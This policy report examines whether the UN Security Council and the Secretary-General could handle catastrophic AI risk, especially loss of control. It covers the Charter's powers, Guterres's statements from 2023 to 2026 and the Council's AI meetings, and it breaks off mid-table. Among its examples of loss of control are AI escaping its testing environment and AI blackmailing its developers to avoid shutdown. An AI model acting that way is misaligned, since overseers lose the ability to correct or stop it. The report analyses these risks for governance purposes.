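# The UN Security Council and the Secretary-General as venues for catastrophic AI risk

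## What the Council and the Secretary-General can do, and what loss of control means

UN member states have given the United Nations Security Council the main responsibility for international peace and security. The Council has fifteen members, and its decisions can bind every UN member state. Since July 2023 it has held several meetings on artificial intelligence (AI), and in September 2026 it held the first one focused on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. Over the same period, UN Secretary-General António Guterres has repeatedly warned of catastrophic AI risk, meaning the risk that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or worse through misuse, conflict or loss of control.

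Loss of control, probably the least familiar item on that list, means that an AI system acts against the intentions of those responsible for it and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. No UN body is responsible for preventing or handling such an event. The UN's human-rights bodies have begun to discuss AI's gravest dangers but have little power to address them. The other candidate for that role is the peace-and-security track, the UN's work on threats to international peace, which the Security Council leads with the Secretary-General's support. Whether it is adequate depends first on the powers of the Council and the Secretary-General.

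### Members, votes and duties

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members of the Council. The General Assembly, where all UN member states sit, elects the other ten members for two-year terms, and these members cannot serve two terms in a row.

Article 27 of the United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, sets the Council's voting rules. Each member has one vote. A decision on procedure needs nine votes, from any nine members. Any other decision needs nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", so a single permanent member can veto a text that the other fourteen support. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto. Even when all five permanent members agree, they need four more votes, so seven of the ten elected members can block a text by withholding theirs.

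Council members treat the decision to put an item on the agenda as procedural, so nine of them can add AI even if a permanent member objects. A resolution that demands something of anyone is substantive, so any permanent member can veto it.

Article 24 of the UN Charter gives the Council "primary responsibility" for peace and security, and in it member states agree that the Council acts on their behalf. In Article 25 they promise to accept and carry out its decisions. The General Assembly can discuss the same questions and make recommendations, but members have made no general promise to follow them. Fifteen governments can therefore decide a matter for the whole membership, which is both the main reason to take a global danger to the Council and the main objection to doing so.

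Article 25 binds states, so the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) have no direct obligations to the Council. A government would have to turn a Council decision into domestic law or official orders and enforce it against the company.

### Recommending and ordering

The Council's powers over disputes and crises come mostly from two chapters of the UN Charter. Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, allows the Council to investigate a dispute or a situation that could lead to one (Article 34). The Council may also recommend a procedure or terms for a settlement, but states can decline these recommendations.

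Chapter VII lets the Council give orders, but Article 39 requires it first to find an act of aggression, a breach of the peace or, at the lowest threshold, a threat to the peace. It can then order measures short of force, such as cutting economic relations or communications (Article 41), or authorise military action (Article 42). Before deciding on either, it may call on the parties to take provisional steps to keep the situation from getting worse (Article 40).

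Suppose an AI system escaped from a laboratory on a permanent member's territory and another state brought a dispute about it to the Council. Article 27 would require the host state, as a party to the dispute, to abstain from voting on a recommendation under Chapter VI, but the host could veto an order under Chapter VII. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, and the supervision of a company's data centre looks like such a matter, but the same paragraph makes an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII. The legal objection that AI laboratories are a domestic affair is therefore weakest under Chapter VII, where the host state can use its veto.

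Neither chapter mentions computers, but this matters little. Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council's work, writes in *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) that the Charter is commonly read as technology-neutral, because its rules concern effects rather than means. It also describes the Council's judgements about what endangers peace as fundamentally political. The Council's fifteen member governments have wide latitude to decide whether something endangers peace.

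### Meetings and texts

The Council's presidency rotates monthly among its members, and presidents often use their month to promote a theme they favour. Much of the Council's discussion of new technologies has happened at thematic meetings, which cover a general subject and can be held without a particular crisis. In a briefing, UN officials or invited experts speak first and the members respond. In an open debate, states outside the Council can also speak but cannot vote. Closed consultations let members bargain in private and leave no official record.

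One or more Council members can also call an Arria-formula meeting on their own initiative. These meetings are informal and produce no Council decision, so they suit subjects on which the full Council is unlikely to agree. According to Security Council Report, Ukraine, then an elected member, used one in March 2017 to discuss "hybrid wars", which mix military force with cyber and other means.

The outcomes of Council meetings vary as much as their formats, and often a meeting produces nothing. A resolution is the strongest text. It goes to a vote under Article 27 and can create binding obligations, though many resolutions only urge or recommend. A presidential statement is a weaker formal text that needs the agreement of all fifteen members, so an elected member that could not block a resolution alone can block a presidential statement. The Council issued one on scientific developments in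 October 2024, after a push by Switzerland and others, but attempts to build on it with regular analysis from the Secretary-General have failed, according to Security Council Report. A press statement ranks lower still. It also needs every member's agreement and serves mainly to show that the members share a view.

### The Secretary-General

Article 97 of the Charter makes the Secretary-General the UN's "chief administrative officer". The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Council's recommendation, which any permanent member can veto. Once in office, the Secretary-General may not take instructions from any government (Article 100).

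The Secretary-General also has a political role. He or she takes part in the Council's meetings without a vote, carries out tasks that the Council assigns, and under Article 99 may bring to its attention any matter that in his or her opinion may threaten peace and security. Beyond that, the Secretary-General relies on influence, through public speeches, private mediation and the power to convene. Guterres used his convening power to set up an expert advisory body on AI. Security Council Report cites the warning in that body's 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, about systems that people might be unable to control or contain. A Secretary-General can therefore keep drawing governments' attention to a danger, but cannot order a state or a company to do anything.

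### Loss of control and its neighbours

Loss of control means that a system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and that those people cannot reliably correct or stop it. Volker Türk (2026), in *HRC63*, his opening statement as UN High Commissioner for Human Rights to the Human Rights Council's September session, gave the illustrations of AI that escapes its testing environment and AI that blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. Either would plainly meet the first condition. Whether it met the second would depend on whether the developers could still reliably correct or stop the system. If they noticed within an hour and shut it down, the incident would be a serious failure but not a loss of control.

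Loss of control varies greatly in severity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses a scale whose top level, Level 5, is a fundamental compromise of control mechanisms in which corrective measures do not work, harm occurs at scale and few options for containment remain. The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually in most cases, as models gain influence over social and economic decisions. Official texts also define it differently. California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both require developers to assess and reduce the risk, but policymakers have no agreed definition precise enough to act on. A vague definition makes false alarms more likely and real early signs harder to recognise.

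Speakers in the Council often conflate loss of control with misuse, autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear command. Researchers mostly treat them as separate subjects. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) has a separate heading for assessing loss-of-control risk. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review by an international group of experts, treats malicious use separately from malfunction and loss of control, according to Computer Weekly.

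Misuse is harm that a person or group intentionally causes using an AI system that does what they want. The usual examples are cyberattacks on infrastructure, mass disinformation and help with biological weapons. Misuse has a culprit, and the Council has long experience of imposing sanctions on named people and groups.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. In the same September address, Türk mentioned reports that fully autonomous drones launched by Russia had killed three Ukrainians the month before. If the reports are right, the drones presumably did what the forces that launched them intended. Such killings raise grave questions under the laws of war, which governments are discussing in separate talks on autonomous weapons, but they are not evidence that anyone lost control of an AI system.

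The worry about AI in nuclear command is that a state will let software influence or even make the decision to launch. Nuclear powers could address much of this worry by promising to keep a person in charge of that decision, but the promise would do nothing about an AI system that had copied itself out of a commercial data centre.

Part of the confusion arises because diplomats use "human control" for all of these. In talks on weapons, it usually means that a person makes, or at least supervises, the decision to use force. In discussions of advanced AI, it means that developers can still correct the system or turn it off. A government could have an officer approve every strike while a laboratory on its territory could not correct or turn off its AI system. The categories can overlap. If a thief stole a model and removed its safeguards, and nobody could then stop it, that would be misuse followed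 by loss of control.

The distinction matters in the Council because most of its tools work by putting pressure on someone, such as a government, an armed group or a supplier. In a pure case of lost control, there may be no hostile party to pressure. The state that hosts the developer could be the first victim, and could also have strong commercial and military reasons to keep quiet.

### Where the human-rights machinery stops

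The UN's human-rights system consists of the 47-member Human Rights Council in Geneva, the independent experts who report to it, the committees that monitor the human-rights treaties, and the UN human rights office, which Türk leads. It deals mainly with the duties that states owe to people under their authority. A typical case has an identifiable victim, a responsible government and an act that has already taken place. Loss of control fits this pattern badly because everyone is a potential victim, the harm would come from a company's AI system, and a finding made afterwards could come too late to be useful.

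The UN can be slow to act even in familiar cases. In February 2025 the Human Rights Council set up a commission of inquiry into abuses in the Kivu provinces of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The commission took about seventeen months, until July 2026, to make its first mission to the country, largely because of hiring restrictions, as states heard at the United Nations' *Organizational meeting of the sixty-third session of the Human Rights Council*. This may be slower than normal, since war zones are hard to work in and the UN was short of money, but it still suggests that the UN could respond too slowly to an emergency that could unfold in days.

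Türk told the Human Rights Council that chronic underfunding and a cash shortage endanger the treaty committees. In ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), a review of the same session, civil society organisations found that cuts were affecting about one in four of the independent experts' thematic mandates. They also complained of the "persistent non-cooperation" of Nicaragua and the United States with the Universal Periodic Review, in which states examine one another's human-rights records. The absence of the United States matters here because several of the leading AI developers are based there.

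None of these bodies can enter an AI company's premises, demand its internal test results or examine a model. The closest thing to a standard for companies is the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding text under which businesses should look for and address the harm they may cause. The principles cover AI developers in principle, but the 2025 report on AI by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights dealt with states and businesses that buy and deploy AI systems without developing them. This focus is sensible because far more organisations buy AI than build it, but it leaves out the laboratories where loss of control would most likely begin. Türk's plan in September was to write to AI companies and urge them to reduce the risks within their power.

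Human-rights lawyers have a good reply to part of this, which is that the right to life includes a duty to prevent. In its General Comment No. 36 of 2018, the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, took the view that the right extends to reasonably foreseeable threats and that a state can violate it even if nobody has died. States must also exercise due diligence against threats from private parties, which means taking reasonable measures that do not impose a disproportionate burden. The UN's human rights chief has said publicly that advanced AI could pose an existential risk, so a government that hosts a frontier developer will find it harder to call the danger unforeseeable. Some human-rights bodies can also carry out inspections. The Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture visits prisons and police cells without waiting for a complaint,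 under a separate treaty whose parties agreed to let it in.

The reply is a much stronger argument about what states owe than about who would hold them to it. China has signed the Covenant but never ratified it. The United States has ratified it but does not accept the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Committee. Even where that procedure applies, complainants must show that they are personally victims, and a risk to all of humanity does not single anyone out. In 1996 the Committee used roughly this reasoning to reject a complaint from residents of Tahiti about French nuclear tests. No treaty gives anyone the right to visit AI laboratories the way the Subcommittee visits prisons.

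### What the Human Rights Council has adopted on AI

The Human Rights Council adopted a resolution titled *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2023) on 14 July 2023. According to Global Partners Digital (2023), which campaigns on digital rights, the resolution emphasised safeguards throughout an AI system's life and added recommendations on human oversight and accountability. *Human Rights* (2024), an April 2024 paper for the Council's President, went further by mentioning threats to human existence in its opening lines. Its chapters dealt with risks to human rights, the digital divide and the Council's own role. In July 2025 the Council adopted another resolution titled *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025) without a vote.

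On 6 October 2026, a month after Türk's warning, the Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15, also without a vote. In *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, written for the Institute for Ethics in AI, the legal scholar Yuval Shany calls it the Council's first resolution on AI and human rights. According to La Télé's *IA : le Conseil des droits de l'homme alerte sur les risques humains* (2026), a Swiss news agency report, the resolution holds that AI systems must comply with international law at every stage, from development to use, and that states should ban applications that do not respect human rights. A human must check any decision in which AI plays a part, and responsibility for it must be clear. Türk's office is to report in a year.

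That account does not mention loss of control. In the ISHR review, civil society groups regretted omissions concerning marginalised groups, freedom of assembly and surveillance, but not loss of control. The demand for human checks comes closest. It could be stretched to require that developers be able to stop their systems, but as reported it means only that a person should review what a machine decides about a loan, a visa or a criminal sentence.

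There are signs of wider interest. *When AI Agents Cross the Line* (2026), by the National Human Rights Commission - Lebanon, connects a warning about AI agents to human control and human rights. Agents here are systems that plan, use tools and act with limited supervision. The warning came from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025. The human-rights bodies can spread such a warning and attach legal duties to it, but Türk's own institutions cannot supply most of what he says the world needs next: agreed red lines among the countries that host AI and supply its makers, independent verification, and closer cooperation on security.

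### Five functions

A home for loss-of-control risk, wherever it was, would have to be able to do five things.

1. Receive a warning. The first people to know would probably be a company's engineers or a government's testers, and they would need somewhere to take the news and some assurance of a response. Human-rights experts accept letters from anyone. The Security Council's formal routes belong to states, the General Assembly and the Secretary-General, so an engineer would have to persuade one of them first.

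2. Establish the facts. The evidence would consist of logs, test results and the model itself, nearly all of it in private hands and much of it commercially or militarily secret. Article 34 allows the Council to investigate, but a power to investigate is not a team that can read the logs. Security Council Report finds that Council members lack even a shared source of analysis on new technologies.

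3. Bind states. Voluntary promises are weak when each country fears that a rival will go on building. The Security Council can impose duties on governments that never agreed to the particular measure. The Human Rights Council cannot.

4. Check compliance. A rule against training or running some kind of system is worth little if nobody can tell whether a laboratory has obeyed it. The Charter provides no inspectors, although Article 29 lets the Council create whatever subsidiary bodies it needs.

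5. Act in an emergency. Article 28 obliges every Council member to keep a representative at UN headquarters at all times, so the Council can meet within hours. The Human Rights Council holds three regular sessions a year and can call special ones. Quick meetings help only if somebody recognises the emergency, and if the Institute for Security and Technology is right that control tends to slip away gradually, there may be no single day on which calling one looks obviously necessary.

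## What Secretary-General Guterres has said about AI as an existential threat

A Secretary-General can pass on a warning without a vote, and Guterres has done so with AI since 2023. That year, when he spoke of AI as a threat to humanity's existence, he was repeating what its developers had said. From January 2024 until the last months of his term in 2026, he also made the claim in his own name, but he didn't make it entirely clear what he meant.

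### 2023: the developers' warning and the nuclear model

The comparison with nuclear war dates from a press briefing on 12 June 2023. In *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity* (2023), Guterres said that the alarm over generative AI was loudest among its designers, who had declared it "an existential threat to humanity on a par with the risk of nuclear war". He added that the world must take their warnings seriously. He then turned to the subject of the briefing, hate and lies on digital platforms, and said that generative AI must not distract from the damage they were already doing. The main proposal he was promoting, a voluntary code of conduct for governments and platforms, had little to do with uncontrolled AI.

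At the same press conference, Guterres said he would be "favorable" to an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Xinhua's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023). The IAEA's inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The idea for a similar AI agency came from AI executives, according to Inquirer's *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023). Guterres gave no date for creating the agency and said he would first set up an advisory body to prepare the options.

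Five weeks later, on 18 July, he spoke at the Security Council's first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, he again attributed the existential warning to AI's creators. Speaking for himself, he said that malicious use could cause "horrific levels of death and destruction", which describes a catastrophe but not extinction, and that AI was one of the long-term global risks the Charter obliges states to reduce together.

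Most of the dangers Guterres listed were forms of misuse, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and deepfakes. He also called the interaction of AI with nuclear weapons and biotechnology deeply alarming. He said little about loss of control. He described malfunctioning systems as "another huge area of concern" without elaborating, and his example of unforeseen consequences was social media.

In that speech Guterres welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity and offered three models for it: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews research. These bodies do very different jobs, so a government could support the proposal without accepting inspections. Guterres did want the new entity to run agreed monitoring mechanisms, which makes it more like the IAEA. But he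 also gave good reasons why the nuclear model fits AI badly: powerful models are already widely available, and private companies lead the field. Nuclear inspectors can also look for physical material, while AI tools, as he noted, can cross borders leaving very little trace.

He also previewed the New Agenda for Peace, his July 2023 policy brief on collective security. In it, he asked states to finish negotiating, by 2026, a binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with the laws of war. He had called for a ban since 2018, but the deadline was new, and it was the only one he set for any of his AI requests. He also recommended national strategies on responsible AI, international norms for its military uses, and a global framework for overseeing data-driven technology in counter-terrorism. Of all these measures, only the national strategies could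 cover a commercial system that its developer cannot stop, and they would leave the problem to each government.

### 2024 and 2025: human control means control of weapons

By January 2024, Guterres was himself calling AI development an existential threat. At the World Economic Forum in Davos that month, he spoke of "serious, even existential threats" from runaway climate chaos and the runaway development of AI. In his General Assembly address that September, he again named the climate crisis and the rapid advance of AI as existential threats. In both speeches, he described the AI threat in terms of the speed of its development.

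Some of his best-known lines from 2024 and 2025 sound more like warnings about loss of control. In December 2024 he told the Council, in a remark about decisions to use force, that humanity's fate must never be left to the "black box" of an algorithm, as UN Geneva's *Humanity's fate can't be left to algorithms, UN chief tells Security Council* reported. He also raised concerns about AI in nuclear weapons, deepfakes and the resources that data centres consume. He wanted international guardrails quickly but gave no date, and in UN Geneva's account he did not repeat the existential claim.

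He used almost the same line on 24 September 2025. In the transcript, United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), it falls under the first of four priorities, human control over the use of force, where he also repeated his call for a binding weapons treaty "by next year". He set no deadline for the other three, which were coherent regulation, reliable information in conflicts, and help for countries that lack AI capacity. Guterres gave no warning comparable to that of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who spoke next and told the Council that AI could come to operate irreversibly outside anyone's control.

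Guterres also spoke of human survival in connection with nuclear weapons. According to a press report in Nukewatch's *Guterres warns humanity on 'knife's edge' as AI raises nuclear war threat*, he warned that the spread of AI multiplies the threat of nuclear war.

### 2026: "runaway" AI

Guterres's language became more specific after the UN's Scientific Panel on AI issued its first findings. In June 2026 the Panel warned that malicious users, or AI acting by itself, could cause catastrophic harm, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. On 6 July, opening the first Global Dialogue, the UN forum where all states discuss AI policy, Guterres said that institutions built for machines that follow commands were not ready for "machines that decide". *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* reports that he also called for "common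 baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. These measures fit loss of control much better than anything he had requested in 2023, because they concerned the most capable systems regardless of who used them or why.

Guterres again called AI an existential threat at a press conference on 16 September. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that he named three such threats facing the world: "runaway artificial intelligence", climate change and growing inequality. Nearly half of his remarks that day were about AI, according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). He named the same three threats six days later in his last address to the General Assembly, according to ABC News' *UN chief says power has polarized the world* (2026).

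Guterres may have used "runaway" to mean a system that nobody can stop, or only to describe the pace of development. At Davos he had applied the word to AI's development, and in July he had said that AI was advancing "at runaway speed". In September he was again mostly worried that development was moving faster than knowledge of the risks. He also included inequality, which suggests a loose use of "existential", since inequality does enormous harm without threatening to end the species.

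Guterres said that voluntary pauses in AI development would not work if they were isolated, unevenly applied and impossible to verify. Xinhua quoted him as saying that if development ought to slow when the risks become too great, "we need more than good intentions". He did not ask for a pause, but he accepted that one might become necessary and that somebody would have to verify it.

On 23 November, at an AI safety summit hosted by the UN and Barbados in Bridgetown, Guterres came closer to describing loss of control. He said systems were behaving in ways "even their developers did not always anticipate", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He also said he would tell his successor that proper control of AI was necessary for "humanity to maintain control of our world", according to Dominican Republic Post's *UN chief calls for world to agree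 on AI oversight* (2026), which used text from Al Jazeera. But he had another kind of control in mind too, and described a historic transfer of power from states to a small number of companies and individuals. That transfer could happen even if every AI system did exactly as its owner wished.

In Bridgetown, Guterres mainly asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That openness would help in an emergency, because other governments can hardly respond to an incident they don't know about.

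The deadline is less clear. Dominican Republic Post quotes him asking states to "develop within the next year" a framework with independent and credible oversight, while allAfrica, using the UN's news service, quotes him asking them to "begin discussions" on one. Opening talks in October 2027 would have met the second request but almost certainly not the first.

He addressed the Security Council the next day. As reported in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he spoke of "working toward" the framework and gave no date. He again asked for common baselines for frontier AI and for accountability that extends to the companies. He singled out three risks to peace: AI on the battlefield, AI-driven falsehoods, and an uncontrolled race between companies and between countries. He illustrated the race with the demand for minerals, energy and water. His proposed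 remedies would suit loss of control over AI quite well, but he did not include it among the risks he listed for the Council, which might have to deal with it.

### What became of the requests

| Request | First made | Wanted by | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A UN agency or similar entity for AI | June 2023 | No date | No agency; the General Assembly created a panel and a forum |
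| Binding ban on autonomous weapons | 2018; deadline added in July 2023 | 2026 | No treaty, and no agreement to negotiate one |
| International process on military AI | July 2023 | No date | An Assembly resolution in 2024; he was still asking for the process in September 2025 |
| Human control of nuclear weapons as a general principle | July 2023 | No date | He was still pressing for it |
| Common baselines for frontier AI | July 2026 | No date | He was still pressing for it |
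| Framework for AI risk, with independent oversight | November 2026 | Within a year, in one version | Too early to judge |

The agency Guterres had proposed lost its monitoring role as the plans developed. His advisory body delivered its final report in September 2024. In remarks published by the United Nations, he listed its recommendations, which included a scientific panel, a global dialogue, a fund and a "small AI Office" at the UN, but no inspectorate. The General Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue in August 2025, a decision he praised in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly Decision to Establish New Mechanisms*. A month later, at the launch of the Global Dialogue, he said the resulting system had three pillars: policy, science and capacity. The UN had ended up with something like the climate panel, one of his three models from 2023. In November 2026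 he again asked for independent oversight, but this time he did not propose an agency to carry it out.

The proposed autonomous weapons treaty is the best test of Guterres's influence because it had a deadline. He wanted states to conclude negotiations by 2026. In November 2026, around 100 countries pushed in Geneva for negotiations on a binding instrument but fell short, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Governments agreed to start drafting rules over two years but left open whether they would be binding, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). By 24 November 2026, Guterres was asking states to launch negotiations urgently, Xinhua reported.

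This is discouraging for the Bridgetown framework. The weapons treaty had a fairly well-defined subject, the support of about half the UN's members and, by The Science Diplomat's count, thirteen years of talks behind it. The framework covers a much wider and faster-moving subject, and Guterres asked for it five weeks before leaving office.

### What speeches can and cannot move

His speeches probably helped put AI on the UN's agenda. He said in his Global Dialogue speech that when he raised the subject in the General Assembly in 2017, only two other leaders mentioned it. By July 2026 the UN had a forum open to every state, and he said in remarks reported by allAfrica that 111 of the participating countries had never before joined a discussion on AI. The forum first met just over three years after the June 2023 press conference.

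It is difficult to say how much of this was Guterres's doing. AI executives had proposed the agency and some governments had called for a UN entity before he backed either idea, and the spread of chatbots would have pushed AI onto the agenda anyway. His influence is easiest to see in the advisory body, which he could appoint himself. States then took up the recommendations that required the least of them, an advisory panel and a forum for discussion. The requests that would have constrained armies or AI companies remain unmet.

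A Secretary-General has little to offer a government that disagrees. On the day of the September 2026 press conference, Slodkowski (2026) reported in *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* that the Secretary-General's warning put him at odds with the US president, who had argued that existing safeguards were sufficient. Without US cooperation, any common baseline would not cover many of the systems it was meant for.

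Guterres has also asked little of the Security Council. He urged it to exercise leadership in 2023 and to lead by example in 2024, and in 2026 he reminded it of its "special duty" to stop technological competition from destabilising peace. He did not ask for a binding resolution in any of his Council speeches on AI, as published or reported.

### Is the language alarmist, or a distraction?

The bluntest criticism has come from the United States. According to the United Nations' *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It', Cautions Secretary-General*, the US representative at the September 2025 Council meeting called "so-called 'existential risks'" one of several ideological fixations that endanger progress. He rejected centralised international control of AI and argued that broad overregulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will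 use AI for tyranny. The worry about centralisation deserves an answer, since a body with real authority over frontier AI would hold a lot of power.

But the charge of alarmism poorly described the speech Guterres had just given. He had not called AI an existential threat that day, and in 2023 he had attributed the idea to the people building the technology, who had commercial reasons to play it down. In February 2026 he called for "less hype, less fear" (Arab News, *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI*, 2026), and in Bridgetown he said that the aim was neither to stop innovation nor to spread fear. The criticism applies better to the occasions, from January 2024 on, when he himself called AI an existential threat. In September 2026 he did so without explaining how the threat would come about or how likely he thought it was, although by then he could point to the Scientific Panel's warning.

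The other complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Guterres raised that concern himself in June 2023, and he has mostly acted on it, giving far more of his speeches to present harms than to loss of control. At the Global Dialogue he proposed a pledge to protect children from unsafe AI and sexual abuse images, and pressed companies to disclose how much carbon, water and land their systems use. Some of his requests would help with both kinds of danger. Independent testing, for example, can catch a chatbot that encourages self-harm as well as a model that resists correction. But even a complete ban on autonomous weapons, which he has also requested, would leave a laboratory free to build a system it could not shut down.

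## The Council's meetings on AI from July 2023 to December 2025

Neither Secretary-General Guterres nor the members asked the Security Council to do much about AI. Between July 2023 and September 2025, the members held three formal and two informal meetings on the subject, none of which led to a Council text. Governments mostly talked about weapons, disinformation, unequal access to the technology and its uses in peacekeeping. When loss of control over AI came up, an outside expert had usually raised it.

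### Why a meeting needs a willing president

Security Council Report counts 23 Council meetings specifically about technology since late 2016, when Spain and Senegal called the first, on cybersecurity. Nearly two-thirds were informal Arria-formula meetings, partly because cyberattacks are a sensitive subject and a member could be accused of one. Meetings on AI have been slightly more formal, with three of the five being official.

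The Council has no agenda item for AI or for technology in general. Its members held the formal AI meetings under "maintenance of international peace and security", which is broad enough to cover almost any subject. The Secretary-General is also not required to report regularly to the Council on technology. In other fields, such reports lead the Council to meet even when no member is keen to. A meeting on AI therefore happens when a government wants one, and a government can most easily arrange one during the month it holds the Council presidency.

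The Council's presidency rotates monthly among its fifteen members, so an elected member holds it once or twice in its two-year term. South Korea held it twice, and used one presidency for a debate on cyber threats (June 2024) and the other for a debate on AI (September 2025). Other governments have other priorities, and the Council's procedures don't limit the time between meetings on AI. Seventeen months passed between the first formal AI meeting and the second, which is a long time in this field.

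### 2023: a British meeting, then disinformation

The United Kingdom called the first formal meeting on AI for 18 July 2023, during its presidency of the Council. James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, chaired it. The briefers were Guterres; Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic; and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

Clark and Zeng said more about loss of control than the governments did. Clark described systems whose makers could not fully predict their behaviour, and asked governments to develop better ways of testing them. Zeng spoke of a risk of human extinction. His long-term worry was that people had given a future superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans, no practical reason to protect them.

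Some members, including Russia, questioned whether the Council should discuss AI at all, and Russia preferred to leave the subject to specialised forums. China supported a central role for the UN in setting principles. The United States concentrated on human rights and warned governments against using AI to censor or repress people.

Brazil, then an elected member, took a middle position on the Council's role in AI. According to Security Council Report, it wanted the Council to stay vigilant and ready to respond to incidents involving AI, but warned that concentrating discussion there would frame AI too much as a security issue. This approach is sensible for most uses of AI, but works less well for an irreversible accident, because responding after the incident would be too late.

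That December, Albania and the United Arab Emirates called an Arria-formula meeting on how AI affects hate speech, disinformation and misinformation. Neither needed to hold the Council presidency to call it. The subject was unrelated to AI systems escaping their developers' control, and most governments had already encountered it at home.

### October 2024: the Council's only text on technology

The Council has adopted only one text on technology as a subject in its own right, presidential statement S/PRST/2024/6 of 21 October 2024. Switzerland drafted the statement, which covers scientific developments in general. Estonia had dropped an attempt at a presidential statement on cybersecurity in 2021.

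In the statement, the members affirmed that scientific developments must be consistent with international law, including the UN Charter. They recognised that different fields of science are converging, which may speed up technological capabilities and bring both promise and risk for peace and for the Council's own work. They also committed to taking scientific advances into account more systematically, but only where appropriate, within the Council's mandate, and only so far as the advances affect international peace and security.

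Security Council Report describes what apparently disappeared in the negotiations:

- language encouraging the Secretary-General, where appropriate, to cover scientific advances in his reports on the situations already before the Council;
- references to expert advice and to partnerships with scientists, which would have supplied the Council with evidence;
- the word "anticipate", which had stood beside the promise to take scientific developments into account.

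The first two would have required very little, since the Secretary-General already writes those reports and listening to a scientist commits nobody to anything. But they would have regularly given the Council information that no single member controlled. The part that survived depends on members remembering their promise.

The loss of "anticipate" matters because a body can take a development into account after the damage is done. The members were willing to agree that science matters to peace, but not to any procedure for finding out how.

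Still, all five permanent members, including Russia, accepted the statement. Later advocates can cite this when a member objects that technology is outside the Council's remit.

### December 2024 and April 2025

The United States called the second formal meeting on AI for 19 December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it. Two experts spoke alongside Guterres: Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University. LeCun is one of the best-known critics of the idea that AI will escape human control, so the Council heard from a very different part of the field than when Zeng briefed it.

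Slovenia, an elected member, asked the Council to address AI risks within its existing mandates and its work on particular countries, supported by briefings. This would have avoided a dispute over a new agenda item. It would also have tied AI to existing conflicts, an approach much better suited to deepfakes in a civil war than to a laboratory accident in a country at peace.

Greece, France and South Korea organised the next discussion, an Arria-formula meeting on 4 April 2025, with Armenia, Italy and the Netherlands as co-sponsors. Its title referred to "safe, inclusive, trustworthy AI" for the maintenance of peace, and the emphasis was on AI as a tool. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that most participating members welcomed continued Council engagement. Several thought AI could help the Council do its job and encouraged peacekeeping missions to adopt tools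 for early warning and countering false information.

Two contributions stood out, both from members the account does not name. One member pointed out that the Council has sometimes told its committees to review new technologies periodically and suggest responses, and proposed that the whole Council do the same. Another called for respect for state sovereignty and opposed using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs or "social order". These positions are in tension, because a government that fears outside interference in its information space will probably also be reluctant to let outsiders examine its AI companies.

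### September 2025: the Korean debate

South Korea held the Council's first open debate on AI on 24 September 2025, during the week when world leaders gather in New York for the General Assembly. President Lee Jae Myung chaired the debate. All fifteen members spoke that afternoon, followed by eleven other states, and the debate resumed the next day.

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, gave the Council the fullest account of loss of control it had yet heard. He chose three risks from the report: concentration of power, malicious use, and misalignment, in which a system pursues something other than what people intended. Loss of control was the extreme case of misalignment. He said that, based on past trends, some systems could surpass most humans at most cognitive tasks in as little as five years, perhaps ten, and that scientists still did not know how to build AI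 that would always follow instructions.

Bengio thought governments should plan for loss of control even if its probability was small. He asked for far more research on safety and for international red lines. He also wanted work on verification technology, because countries that distrust one another will need a way to check that an agreement is being kept. The other expert, Yejin Choi of Stanford, told members that a handful of companies in a few countries build the most advanced models, and that these models perform badly in many languages other than English.

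The governments' speeches were closer to Choi's subject than to Bengio's third risk. In the United Nations transcript of the first afternoon, the fifteen Council members divided their attention roughly like this:

| Subject | Members that raised it, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Weapons or other military and national-security uses | 15 |
| Disinformation or fake content | 11 |
| Using AI for peacekeeping or conflict prevention | 10 |
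| Unequal access to AI, or the digital divide | 10 |
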